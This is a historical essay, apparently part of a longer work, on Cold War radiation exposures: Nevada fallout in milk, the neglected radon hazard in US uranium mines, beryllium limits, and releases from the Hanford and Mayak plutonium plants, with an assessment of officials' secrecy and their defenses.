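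No safety limit for fallout in milk existed, so Johnson and colleagues used a proposed emergency limit for water. They first measured the samples at least six days after the test, then calculated backward to estimate the contamination on the day of purchase. The earliest St. George sample, probably from a milking on the evening of the test, had an estimated 0.459 microcuries per liter, against a limit of 0.405 for that day. The other samples were well below their limits, and five had no detectable contamination. The scientists concluded that the milk was not in itself a hazard, although by their own figures the earliest St. George sample was 13 percent over the limit.

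The milk tests may also have missed much of the iodine. Ortmeyer and Makhijani quote Morgan Seal, a Public Health Service monitor, who recalled that the monitors treated milk with perchloric acid and knew that such methods removed all the iodine. Johnson and colleagues used nitric acid, but they boiled the milk dry up to six times, which could have had the same effect. They checked for losses by adding fallout material to clean milk, and recovered nearly all of the material. But they had made it from a filter already reduced to ash, so the iodine may have escaped before the check began.

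The scientists correctly inferred that the contamination had come mainly through what the animals ate. The evidence that this mattered for people accumulated quickly. Ortmeyer and Makhijani list some of it:

- In 1953 researchers at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium site, fed iodine-131 to sheep, measured it in their milk and suggested that it would turn up in dairy products.
- In 1954 AEC-funded research linked iodine in the thyroids of Tennessee animals to nuclear tests.
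- In 1955 scientists from the company that ran Hanford told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was about ten thousand times too high to protect grazing animals, and that people who drank their milk needed about the same reduction.

In 1957 a fire at Windscale, a British nuclear plant, released at least 16,200 curies of iodine-131, and officials had the milk from 200 square miles poured away. In a 1962 statement quoted by Good, Arthur Wolff of the US Public Health Service said that iodine in milk from the Cedar City area in May 1953 would have reached levels comparable to those after Windscale. Wolff added that nobody had been looking at internal exposure at the time.

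This is at least partly a reasonable excuse for the Harry test, but a poor one for the 1955 and 1957 test series, which were also among the main sources of iodine-131.

### The sheep

Almost 4,400 sheep died in the St. George area in the spring and summer of 1953, according to Good. Ranchers saw sores on the animals, wool that came away in the wind, and stillborn or deformed lambs. The AEC sent veterinarians and had its laboratories test the effects of radiation on sheep. One veterinarian wrote that radiation had been at least a contributing factor. In January 1954 the AEC announced that radioactivity had nothing to do with the deaths.

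Ranchers later sued and lost. Malnutrition, which officials blamed, may have killed some of the sheep, and the symptoms alone do not establish the cause of death. But the AEC had presented a disagreement among its own investigators as a clear finding. It also judged the sheep largely by estimates of their external dose, although they had been eating contaminated plants. When Doug Clark, a rancher, asked what radiation did to a sheep's internal organs, a question that mattered for children as well as sheep, the AEC's side called him a "dumb sheepman."

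### Advice for neighbors and for film makers

Before the 1955 test series, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent people living near the Nevada Test Site a booklet, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955). It gave some useful advice: drivers should look away from the flash, people should open their windows before the blast, and anyone caught in fallout might need to bathe and change clothes. It also described real improvements, including stricter weather rules and taller towers, which reduced local fallout. But it never mentioned milk, and it told readers that "your best action is not to be worried about fall-out" and that owners of Geiger counters should not be bothered if their instruments went off the scale.

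The AEC wrote in the booklet that fallout above the expected low levels was extremely unlikely in any inhabited place. The booklet's opening message is dated February 1955, the month of Strauss's private remark about plastering St. George. The AEC had also made a film featuring residents of the town, and used one section to tell viewers that fallout was nothing to worry about. Farmers got a booklet on protecting livestock and food supplies in 1957, six years after the tests began.

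Photographic companies got better information than people living downwind did. Fallout from the Trinity test contaminated packing material made in Indiana, which then fogged Eastman Kodak's X-ray film. After the first Nevada test in January 1951, snow brought fallout to Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, where Geiger counters read 25 times the normal level. Kodak complained and threatened to sue. The AEC agreed to tell the company in advance about tests and where fallout was likely to go, and later gave maps and forecasts to the whole industry.

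At a Senate hearing in October 1997, Senator Tom Harkin asked where the maps for dairy farmers had been (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60*, 1998). Part of the answer is that fallout can ruin film in amounts far too small to hurt anyone, so the AEC's warnings to Kodak did not mean that officials thought the public was in danger. The warnings do show that officials had forecasts and could share them without stopping the tests. Kodak also had its own Geiger counters and lawyers, so, unlike a dairy family, it could detect the damage, trace it to the AEC and threaten to make the AEC pay.

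### A study that stayed in the files

In the early 1960s the Public Health Service began two studies in Utah, which the epidemiologist Joseph Lyon described at the 1997 hearing. In one, Edward Weiss found about three times the expected number of leukemia deaths among people under 19 in the state's two southwestern counties. Officials met at the White House in 1965 and decided not to publish the results, saying that the numbers were small and that the findings would alarm the public without being conclusive. The other study found no excess of thyroid cancer, and officials used it to reassure people, even though the researchers had not asked how much milk each child drank.

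Lyon's team later found excess leukemia and thyroid tumors in the region. The thyroid result rested on only 18 tumors, eight of them cancers, and Lyon, who was in a long dispute with federal agencies over funding, was not neutral. But a small number of cases is a reason to extend research, and the government did not follow up Weiss's study.

### The National Cancer Institute's reconstruction

In 1982 Congress ordered estimates of how much iodine-131 Americans had received from the Nevada tests, and the National Cancer Institute published them in 1997. The researchers began with sheets of sticky film that the AEC had set out around the country in the 1950s to catch fallout. The film recorded total radioactivity, so they calculated how much was iodine-131. They used statistical methods and rainfall records to fill the gaps between stations. For each of more than 3,000 counties, they then estimated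 how much iodine landed on pasture, how much the cows ate, how long the milk took to reach people and how much people of different ages drank.

The roughly 160 million Americans of the time received an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad (0.02 gray). Averages in the worst-hit counties were around 15 rad, and young children typically received three to seven times their county's average. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, told the hearing that some children who drank a lot of milk may have received 100 rad or more. Ortmeyer and Makhijani contrast these results with the estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 rad that Congress heard in 1959. Klausner responded to such criticism by saying that in the 1960s scientists had published estimates of 4 to 120 rad for children. Both points are fair, since specialists had better information long before the public did.

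Specialists also disagreed about the doses. A 1962 AEC study estimated that the Harry test alone gave children in St. George thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rad, and the AEC tried to suppress the study. The more recent estimate for a girl born there in 1951 is about 30 rad from all the Nevada tests. The estimates probably differ in part because the AEC study dealt with fresh milk and the later one with an ordinary diet.

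The NCI first estimated that the iodine would cause up to 75,000 thyroid cancers, before it settled on its central figure of 49,000 and the wide range around it. The 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council found the NCI's methods generally reasonable. The review committee checked the total dose with a rough calculation of its own and got a figure about twice as large, which it considered good agreement. But it thought the NCI had been too confident in putting the national average between 1 and 4 rad, and gave a range of 0.25 to 15 rad.

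The committee had more serious doubts about the county figures. The NCI had fallout measurements from fewer than 100 places. Its estimate of the average dose in Custer County, Idaho, was 15.7 rad, but the margin of error ran from about 1 to 226 rad. Cancer registries showed little sign of an increase that followed the fallout, so the committee thought the true number of extra cancers was probably in the lower part of the NCI's range. That could still mean more than ten thousand people. The kind of thyroid cancer linked to radiation is seldom fatal, and 90 percent of patients are alive 30 years after diagnosis.

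The institute had finished most of the work about six years before it published. Ortmeyer and Makhijani argue that earlier release could have led to screening and perhaps saved lives. The committee found no good evidence that screening improves survival and warned that it could lead to unnecessary surgery. If the committee was right, this delay did much less harm than the failure to warn people in the 1950s, when they could still have avoided the dose.

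### The case for saying little

Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who used to get up early to watch the explosions, defended the officials in a statement for the 1997 hearing. He wrote that they had meant well and had convinced themselves, as well as the public, that the risk was negligible. Many probably did believe this, but their belief is a weak defense, because the monitors who chose not to question farmers were also choosing not to find out whether it was true.

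Officials also feared that a notice about milk would cause panic, but they had already asked everyone in St. George to stay indoors, which was surely more alarming. In 1962, state officials in Utah and Minnesota decided to keep contaminated milk off the market. In September of that year, the Federal Radiation Council, which set federal radiation guidelines, said such measures might do more harm than good. Its chairman later argued that they would have caused malnutrition. That argument assumes children would have gone without milk, but they could have drunk stored milk.

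Replacing St. George's fresh milk as a precaution would have been cheap and would not have delayed any tests. If everyone in the town drank half a liter a day, a three-week supply would have been about 47,000 liters, or some $12,000 at roughly 25 cents a quart. The AEC already had a contractor in Las Vegas to investigate claims for blast damage, most of which came from that area.

In a booklet for people living near the Nevada test site, the Atomic Energy Commission said the tests helped to "buy" precious time. The Soviet threat was a better argument for testing than for keeping quiet about the risks. It did not justify letting children drink contaminated milk when their parents could have bought canned milk.

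The officials' case is more persuasive if a warning would have lost them the test site. Three days after Harry, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert warned that one more unforeseeable incident could end testing in the United States. Telling parents to throw away milk might have been that incident. Testing would then have had to move to the Pacific, the setback that Libby wanted to avoid. If so, officials kept the site partly because the people around it did not know enough to object, even though the AEC's booklet called them "active participants" in the test program.

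## Why the uranium mines went unventilated

American uranium miners met people who knew how much radiation the miners were getting, while people living downwind of the Nevada tests rarely met anyone who knew their own doses. From 1950 the US Public Health Service (PHS) sent engineers to measure the air in the mines and doctors to examine the men. By early 1951 the PHS believed that the air was probably harmful and that ventilation would make it much safer. Yet most small mines had no ventilation until the 1960s or later, and the government gave the miners no written warning until 1959.

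The fullest account is *The Uranium Miners* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a panel that President Bill Clinton set up to examine the government's Cold War radiation research.

The AEC created the industry. In 1948 it announced that it would buy all the uranium ore anyone mined, at a guaranteed price, to reduce its dependence on the Belgian Congo and Canada. Several thousand men went to work in the region where Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah meet. Many were Navajo, and some of the mines were on the Navajo reservation. *Once Upon a Mine* (Arnold 2014) quotes George Tutt, a former miner, who remembered feeling fortunate because the mine was within walking distance, while railroad jobs were as far away as Denver.

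### What officials knew by 1951

Miners in the Erz Mountains, on the border between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic, had been dying young for centuries. In 1879 two researchers identified the disease as cancer and reported that it killed about 75 percent of the miners. By 1932 both Germany and Czechoslovakia were treating it as an occupational disease that deserved compensation.

The likely cause of the miners' lung cancer was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of uranium ore. Wilhelm Hueper, of the US National Cancer Institute, argued this in a 1942 review. But skeptics pointed out that the ore also contained arsenic and cobalt, that animals breathing pure radon did not get cancer, and that the calculated dose to the lungs seemed too small to cause it.

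In 1951 William Bale, of the University of Rochester, and John Harley, of the AEC's own New York office, found that the calculation had left out radon's decay products. Radon is chemically inert, so a miner breathes most of it out. But it decays into radioactive forms of polonium, bismuth and lead, which are solids that stick to dust. The dust lodges in the lungs, where these solids go on decaying. Some give off alpha radiation, which travels only a tiny distance through tissue and so delivers all its energy to the lining of the airways. Including the decay products raised the calculated lung dose by a factor of 76, enough to explain the European cancers. The finding also explained the animal results, because the animals had breathed the gas without the dust.

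The risk to American miners was still somewhat uncertain, because they worked shorter hours than the Europeans had and often moved on to other jobs. But radon levels in the American mines were higher than those reported from Europe, and fans would remove both radon and dust, so nobody needed to know the exact risk before installing them.

### How the mines were left to the states

Merril Eisenbud, who ran the health laboratory at the AEC's New York office, made the first radon measurements in the region. In 1948 Eisenbud and the New York office, which bought the AEC's uranium, recommended writing health requirements into the contracts with mine operators. The AEC's medical and raw materials divisions refused, arguing that the law gave the AEC no authority over safety in mines. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered uranium only after its "removal from its place of deposit in nature," so it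 did not cover the air in the mines.

In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Merril Eisenbud* (1995), Eisenbud recalled that Bill Kelley, the manager of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) New York office, would not sign uranium contracts without safety standards. The AEC then moved uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud blamed this on a lawyer who believed in states' rights, not on malice. He said the Atomic Energy Act did not make the AEC responsible for the mines, but nothing in it stopped the agency from taking responsibility.

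Others at the AEC saw that the states could not do the job. In May 1949 A. E. Gorman, a sanitary engineer, noted that Colorado might have only two inspectors to check health conditions in all its mines. He thought that the AEC, as the main buyer, had a moral responsibility to act through its contracts even if uranium became more expensive. He doubted that this would seriously affect production.

In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a lawsuit by Navajo miners, federal judge Copple found that none of the western mining states had the trained staff or equipment to control radiation when the PHS began its study. Arizona's mine inspector had no legal power to set or enforce radiation limits during the 1950s. Colorado eventually built an effective program but didn't begin serious enforcement until around 1960.

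At a closed AEC meeting in January 1956, Roy Albert of the medical division said the tentative plan was to "sit tight" and let the states take the lead. Eisenbud replied that the industry existed only because the government needed uranium, and that if the price did not cover ventilation, the AEC should raise it.

Colorado's governor, Steve McNichols, made a similar complaint in 1960. According to TIME, he said the AEC paid so little for uranium that small operators could not afford ventilation. McNichols had a reason to shift the blame, since Colorado had the legal power to close dangerous mines. But the AEC set the price, and the states would have faced the political consequences of closing mines that could not meet a safety limit at that price.

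### The Public Health Service study

The Public Health Service (PHS) could not enter private mines without the owners' permission. To get it, PHS officials agreed not to alarm the miners or identify individual mines in their reports. Copple found that the officials also feared many miners would quit if they heard about the cancer risk.

In February 1950 Duncan Holaday, the engineer who directed the study, reported on four mines on the Navajo reservation. The radon levels were "beyond all expectations," and he wanted controls as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951, Public Health Service staff told the Atomic Energy Commission that radon in the mines was probably high enough to injure people and that ventilation could reduce it. The group recommended better ventilation but considered it unrealistic to set a radon limit for the mines. Factories and laboratories already had a limit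 of 10 picocuries of radon per liter of air (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute), and radon in the mines was ten to a thousand times that limit.

The study followed a fixed group of men and compared their deaths with the number expected from death rates in the states where they lived. Doctors took X-rays and samples of blood and urine, and asked about each man's work. The PHS then tracked the men through questionnaires, newspaper obituaries and government records, and kept in touch with 95 percent of the original group.

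The doctors told miners about any abnormal results, but they did not tell them that the air could cause cancer. They used interpreters mainly to take the medical and work histories of Navajo miners who did not speak English, and told these men that the examination was part of a study of uranium miners' health. According to Arnold, the Navajo language had no word for radioactivity when the mining companies arrived.

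Government agencies also limited what outsiders could learn. The PHS restricted its 1952 interim report to officials and mining companies, and the press release began with the statement that there was no evidence of health damage from radioactivity. The statement was true but misleading, because the men had been mining for only a few years and the cancers take ten years or more to appear. Hueper reported that, at the AEC's request, the National Cancer Institute ordered him to remove the European cancer figures from a talk to Colorado doctors, which he then declined to give.

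Bale, who had helped show how dangerous the mines were, approved of the PHS's discretion. Stewart Udall, who represented the miners in court and so was not neutral, quotes a report in which Bale praised PHS researchers at Marysvale, Utah, for working "without unduly alarming the miners."

The PHS argues that it would otherwise have had no access to the mines, and its data eventually helped bring in controls. But a regulation in force from 1951 allowed the surgeon general to break a promise of confidentiality to prevent a grave danger to public health. Holaday told a court in 1983 that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing." ACHRE's members disagreed about whether the PHS should have refused the owners' terms or accepted them and warned the miners anyway.

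By 1990, 410 of about 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, compared with about 75 expected. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which continued the study, gives separate figures for white and non-white miners, most of the latter Navajo:

| Group | Men | Lung cancer deaths | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White miners | 3,238 | 371 | about 64 |
| Non-white miners | 757 | 34 | about 10 |

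Smoking may account for some of the extra deaths, since many of the white miners smoked. But the risk of lung cancer rose with exposure to radon's decay products, and nonsmokers had a raised risk too. ACHRE cites estimates that radon caused more than half of the lung cancers among the white miners in the study and among Navajo miners in New Mexico. The white miners also had 41 deaths from dust diseases and similar lung conditions, when fewer than two were expected. Better ventilation would therefore probably have saved lives even if the skeptics had been right about radon.

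Lung cancer had been rare among the Navajo, few of whom smoked. Arnold describes a 1984 study in which 72 percent of 32 Navajo men with lung cancer had mined uranium, compared with none of 64 Navajo men with other cancers. Shuey (2021), in *Summary of Research Findings Supporting RECA Reform Legislation*, cites a later study that attributed two-thirds of new lung cancers among Navajo men between 1969 and 1993 to uranium mining.

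### From a suggested limit to a federal standard

The PHS used Bale and Harley's work to define a new unit, the working level, which is 300 picocuries of radon's decay products per liter of air. A miner who works about 170 hours, roughly a month, in air at one working level receives one working level month. In 1955 the PHS proposed one working level as the limit for mines, but it could not require mines to meet it.

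In October 1958 the surgeon general, LeRoy Burney, told the AEC that about 1,500 men were working in some 300 mines with poor controls or none. In one state the median radon level was five times the recommended limit, and some mines had more than 50 times the limit. ACHRE considered 200 working level months a reasonable, if rough, point at which radon became the more likely cause of a miner's lung cancer. A miner would reach that total in 40 months at five working levels and in four months at 50. Even at the recommended limit of one working level, it would take less than 17 years.

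Burney suggested that the government, as the only buyer, could require mines to meet federal standards. AEC lawyers repeated that the agency had no such authority. But in 1959 the AEC began enforcing controls in mines on land it leased to private operators. Inspectors temporarily closed sections of some mines, and within ten months radon levels had fallen sharply.

Late that year the PHS finally gave miners a pamphlet that mentioned lung cancer. It did not say how large the risk was or mention the European miners. In 1960 the PHS showed the governors of the mining states that white miners were dying of lung cancer at four and a half times the expected rate or more. The PHS had no suitable comparison figures for the Navajo, so Navajo miners' deaths did not count toward this evidence.

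A federal committee had already advised against taking over mine safety from the states, and discussion continued for several more years. In 1967 Willard Wirtz, the secretary of labor, announced the first enforceable federal standard, 0.3 working levels, under a 1936 law on working conditions in government contracts. At that limit, a miner would take about 55 years to reach 200 working level months. The government phased in the standard, first allowing 12 working level months a year and then, from 1971, four.

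Shuey writes that Victor Archer, one of the doctors who ran the study, concluded in 2004 that the epidemic had become inevitable because researchers set aside the European evidence and waited for American miners to develop cancer.

### Why beryllium workers got limits

The AEC dealt very differently with beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear weapons. Beryllium dust can cause an illness like pneumonia after one heavy exposure or a few weeks of smaller ones. It can also cause a chronic lung disease that may take years to appear. By 1947 there were reports of about 500 acute cases in the United States, about 12 of them fatal, and 40 chronic cases, according to *What seest thou else in the dark backward and abysm of time?*.

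People who had never worked with beryllium also fell ill. Five people living near a plant in Lorain, Ohio, died, and a Cleveland newspaper reported on the outbreak in 1948. Michaels and Monforton, in *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'*, quote a 1947 AEC report that warned of "publicity and public indignation." Some of the plants were in populous areas, and companies were already having trouble recruiting workers.

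In 1948 the AEC set tentative limits, including one of 2 micrograms of beryllium per cubic meter of workplace air. Eisenbud and a colleague had chosen that figure in the back of a taxi, without data on how much exposure made people sick. The AEC's medical division again wanted to leave enforcement to the states, but the New York office made its suppliers comply anyway, and the acute disease almost disappeared.

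Chronic beryllium disease continued after exposure limits came in. ACHRE reports that nobody fell ill after that point, but Michaels and Monforton cite a national registry with at least 20 chronic cases by 1972 among workers hired after 1949. Wambach writes in *The Riddles of Beryllium* that doctors had largely stopped looking for cases by the 1960s. A blood test developed in the 1980s later helped reveal many more, including those of a secretary and a security guard at a weapons plant near Denver.

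Comparing beryllium with different groups of uranium mines helps to separate the effects of delay, visibility and legal power.

| Hazard | Delay before illness | Visibility to the public | Federal legal power | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute beryllium disease | Days to months | High | Disputed; the AEC used contracts | Limits from 1948; disease nearly disappeared |
| Chronic beryllium disease | Often years | High near Lorain, then low | Same | Same limits; cases went largely unnoticed |
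| Radon in private mines | Ten years or more | Low | Disputed | No enforceable federal limit until 1967 |
| Radon in AEC-leased mines | Ten years or more | Low | Clear, through the leases | Enforcement from 1959 |
| Radon in mines on the Navajo reservation | Ten years or more | Low | The Interior Department could close mines | No enforceable radon limit until 1967 |

Legal power was not enough to get the mines ventilated. The Interior Department had been responsible for safety in mines on the reservation since 1944. It closed some because of dust when an Arizona inspector reported them, but it had no radon limit to enforce and did not set one. The AEC could have acted in its leased mines years before it did. Clear authority was not necessary either, since the AEC controlled beryllium through contracts without any specific legal duty to do so. Uranium differed in practice because, Copple found,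 the AEC's contracts were with the mills that processed ore, not with the mines. Even so, the AEC could have told the mills to buy only from mines with adequate ventilation.

Officials already knew about the danger from the European evidence, so the delay before miners fell ill mattered mainly because it left reporters with no sick miners to write about. The PHS's silence removed the other way for the public to find out. Chronic beryllium disease was also slow, but it attracted attention in Lorain because it was unusual and several people near one factory had it. Lung cancer was familiar, and many miners had moved on before they got it. The comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference came from delay and how much from visibility, because the miners' disease was both slow and hard to notice.

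Beryllium producers also had more incentive to protect workers than uranium mine owners did. Sick beryllium workers quit and frightened off replacements, so protecting them helped production, whereas miners who knew nothing about the danger kept working. Beryllium producers also often had contracts that covered their costs plus a profit, while a mine owner had to pay for fans out of a fixed ore price.

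### Whether national security required it

Navajo miners and the families of miners who had died sued the government, and their case came to trial in 1983. Judge Copple accepted that officials had needed an uninterrupted supply of uranium for urgent national security purposes, and he dismissed the case because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. But he also called the miners' situation a tragedy that "cries for redress," and Congress passed a compensation law six years after his ruling.

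ACHRE rejected the security defense, finding no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to ventilate the mines. Holaday testified that he was never instructed to hold back for that reason. A lack of documents is weak evidence on its own, but the closed meeting in 1956 is stronger evidence. Albert could have spoken freely there about the need for bombs, but instead said that it would be unusual for the federal government to enter the mining industry.

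The best evidence for the defense is a 1960 statement by Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines that 98 percent of the mines would have to stop work if the state enforced the limit proposed in 1955. An immediate ban on mining above that limit might well have interrupted the supply, but the government could have phased in the limit and paid for fans. Copple himself found that ventilation would have been relatively inexpensive and that mine operators had successfully resisted it. The quick improvement in the AEC's leased mines also suggests that controls were practical.

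The timing also weakens the defense that scarcity was the main obstacle to safer mines. The AEC bought about 650,000 pounds of uranium oxide in 1950 and more than 30 million in 1959. According to Copple, the industry began to contract when demand fell in 1956. The mines should have become safer as scarcity eased, but a survey of 371 mines in 1959 found more with unacceptable radon levels than the year before.

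Fear for the uranium supply better explains why miners were not warned than why the mines were not ventilated. Miners who knew the risks might have quit or demanded higher pay. But they might also have refused to work without ventilation, which would have given the owners a reason to install it.

### Uranium mines outside the United States

The Soviet Union got much of its early uranium from the same mountains where doctors had first identified the miners' cancer. On the German side, a Soviet-controlled company called Wismut employed about 400,000 people over its lifetime. In its first years, men drilled without water in poorly ventilated tunnels, and the company began to introduce better ventilation and wet drilling only in the mid-1950s. On the Czechoslovak side, the government sent political prisoners to camps around the mines at Jáchymov. Both governments had legal power over their mines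 and local knowledge of the disease, but the miners had little chance to object, and the prisoners could not quit.

Most of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where Congolese laborers worked for a Belgian company under colonial rule. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute published an analysis of lung cancer in eleven groups of underground miners around the world, including a Czech group but no Congolese one.

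## Workers and neighbours of the plutonium plants

Reactors turned a little of the mined uranium into plutonium, the explosive in the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs and in the first Soviet bomb. The United States made the plutonium for the two American bombs at Hanford, in Washington State, and the Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, in the southern Urals.

### From uranium to plutonium

Operators load uranium into a reactor, where neutrons convert some of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. Fission products, the highly radioactive fragments of split atoms, also build up in the fuel. They expose reactor workers to gamma rays, which irradiate the whole body from outside.

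Workers at a chemical separation plant then dissolve the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. They work near the fission products and can also breathe in plutonium. Iodine gas bubbles out of the acid and leaves through the stack, drifting toward the neighbours. Most of the other fission products stay in the liquid, which the plant must store or dump. At the last plant, workers turn the plutonium into metal. Their main danger is dust, because inhaled plutonium settles in the lungs, liver and bones and gives off alpha radiation there for years.

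The simplest protection against iodine-131 is to let the fuel cool before dissolving it, since only about 0.04 percent of the iodine remains after 90 days. Cooling ties up uranium and delays the first batch, but later batches can come out at the same rate as they would without cooling. The delay therefore matters most in a program rushing to build its first bomb.

### Hanford's iodine

General Groves chose Hanford in 1942 because the Columbia River could cool the reactors and few people lived nearby. The plant was built to deliver plutonium in time for use in the war, and it did. ACHRE reports that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. The National Park Service puts the total up to 1972 at 739,000 curies, so about 93 percent escaped in the first four years.

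Hanford's radiation staff soon recognized iodine as the most immediate hazard. They timed releases for favorable weather, let the fuel cool for longer and, from 1948, used scrubbers or filters on the exhaust. The AEC took over in 1947, and its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. The neighbors did not know about the iodine, so they had not demanded these reductions. Officials evidently could act on a hazard without outside pressure once the deadline had passed.

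Officials at the Hanford plutonium plant were much less willing to tell people about contamination than to measure it. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, around nearby farms and introduced Herde as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. Herde held a radiation detector to the animals' thyroids while the farmers weren't looking. In 1954 Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish until many years later, partly to avoid bad publicity and partly because the figures might reveal how much plutonium it was making.

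### The Green Run

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test. The Air Force now wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they released. Earlier trial flights had detected Hanford's gases no more than two miles away, because the plant had reduced its emissions. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed that the plant would release more.

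Early on 3 December, operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. A quarter of the iodine remains after 16 days, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. About 8,000 curies of iodine went up the stack, almost certainly more than on any other day at Hanford. Workers called such fuel "green," and the operation became known as the Green Run.

The plan called for weather that would keep the gas off the ground until it was well diluted. The weather did not turn out as planned, but Jack Healy, of Hanford's radiation safety staff, gave the go-ahead the evening before the release. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud hung over the area for several days, and readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level that Hanford considered acceptable for continuous grazing. Parker judged the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that the radiation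 staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests."

ACHRE points out that scientists did not yet know that milk was the main route by which iodine reached people. Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly if they had known. This defense is only partly fair, because Hanford had been secretly checking farm animals' thyroids since 1946, so its staff had reason to suspect that iodine was getting into the food chain.

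The Green Run seems to have produced little useful intelligence. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work omit it, and a 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentions it only in a list of times when a certain instrument was used. The government kept the release secret until 1986. It had good reason to hide the purpose, since the Soviet Union might have learned to hide its own emissions, but it could have disclosed the risk without revealing the purpose. Security officers were able to invent a reason to examine cows, so they could presumably have invented one to keep the cows indoors.

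Concern about lawsuits also encouraged secrecy. Mark Goodman, who studied the releases for ACHRE, writes that the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in declassification to protect the agency and its officials from legal liability.

### Mayak's first years

Mayak's managers were racing to end the American nuclear monopoly. They started the first reactor in June 1948 and produced the first plutonium concentrate in February 1949. The plant had turned it into metal by August, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on the 29th.

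Reactor workers at Mayak received an average of 0.94 sieverts in 1949, more than three times the plant's own limit of about 0.3 sieverts a year, according to *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli 2008). At the chemical separation plant, the yearly average stayed above 0.7 sieverts from 1949 to 1953 and peaked at about 1.1 in 1951. In the worst years, up to 1.8 percent of the workers at one of these plants received more than 4 sieverts, which could have killed them if received all at once. Mayak did not bring yearly doses down to about 0.05 sieverts until 1957.

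Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, estimated the total doses of 25,757 workers over their careers:

| First hired | Workers | Average gamma dose (gray) | Average plutonium dose to the liver, where tested (gray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 9,213 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1954–58 | 4,221 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1959–63 | 4,378 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1964–72 | 3,675 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
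| 1973–82 | 4,270 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Forty-three Mayak workers had acute radiation sickness after sudden exposures, according to *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* (2026).

Hanford's workers fared much better than Mayak's. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* describes Mayak's average external doses as larger than those of the Japanese bomb survivors and substantially larger than those at Hanford. Hanford's staff seem to have recorded some very small readings as zero, which may have understated doses somewhat but could not account for so large a gap. *Reanalysis of Hanford data*, by researchers at the University of Birmingham, attributes about 3 percent of Hanford workers' cancer deaths before 1987 to radiation at work, but this estimate is disputed.

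### The Techa River and the Kyshtym explosion

Hanford stored most of the fission products from its fuel, but Mayak at first poured its own into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant discharged more than 100 petabecquerels (about 2.7 million curies) of radioactivity, nearly all of it in the two years from December 1949.

Some 28,000 people lived along the Techa, and nobody warned them. A survey in the summer of 1951 found heavy contamination, and Mayak diverted its most radioactive waste from the river to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. By 1953 it was also storing concentrated waste in steel tanks. Mayak could therefore do without the river within a few years of starting up. Storing the waste from the start would have taken time and steel while the Soviet Union was still trying to build its first bomb, but most of the dumping into the river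 came after the 1949 test.

The authorities banned some uses of the river from 1951 and moved about 7,500 people out of the upper villages between 1953 and 1961. By then, Standring and colleagues note, the villagers had received most of their dose. Average doses by village ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts. The evacuation did not include Muslyumovo, a village farther downstream that was almost entirely Bashkir in 1995. This has led to suspicions of ethnic discrimination, but Tatars and Bashkirs made up only 24 percent of the people exposed along the river. Most of the others were Russian, so ethnicity cannot be the main reason that Mayak used the Techa.

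In September 1957 one of the waste tanks exploded, in what became known as the Kyshtym accident. About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell close to the tank. The wind spread the rest, about 74 petabecquerels, over a strip about 300 kilometers long where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them at various times. The 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages received the highest doses, on average 0.57 sieverts to the bone marrow. In 1967 Lake Karachay partly dried out, and the wind carried its contaminated sediment over an area with 41,500 people.

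### How the danger followed status

Besides scientists and technicians, Mayak depended on people who had little choice about being there. The historian Kate Brown (2010) notes in *The Forsaken* that many people picture a nuclear plant run by highly educated staff. Some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labor camps reportedly helped to build Mayak. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes a CIA document reporting that about 25,000 captured soldiers were in the area in 1956. They had fought under General Vlasov, who had sided with Germany.

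After the 1957 explosion, the army sent conscripts to clean up. According to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, one of them was an 18-year-old called Lev, whose daughter Nadezhda Kutepova later became a human rights lawyer.

The permanent staff lived in a closed town, now called Ozersk, with better housing and supplies than the camps and villages around it. Most of them were Russian, while many of the prisoners, soldiers and farmers outside belonged to other ethnic groups. Officials recorded the outsiders' radiation exposures poorly or not at all. The permanent staff wore film badges, but even they could not freely see their dose records because these were secret.

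Hanford had its own company town, Richland. Physics World, introducing an interview with Brown, describes the workers at both plants as extremely well paid. According to the Wilson Center, Brown has asked why two plants that employed hundreds of thousands of people produced no significant whistleblowers for decades. Pay and secrecy are both plausible reasons. A worker who complained risked losing a home as well as a job, and most workers would not have known enough to complain.

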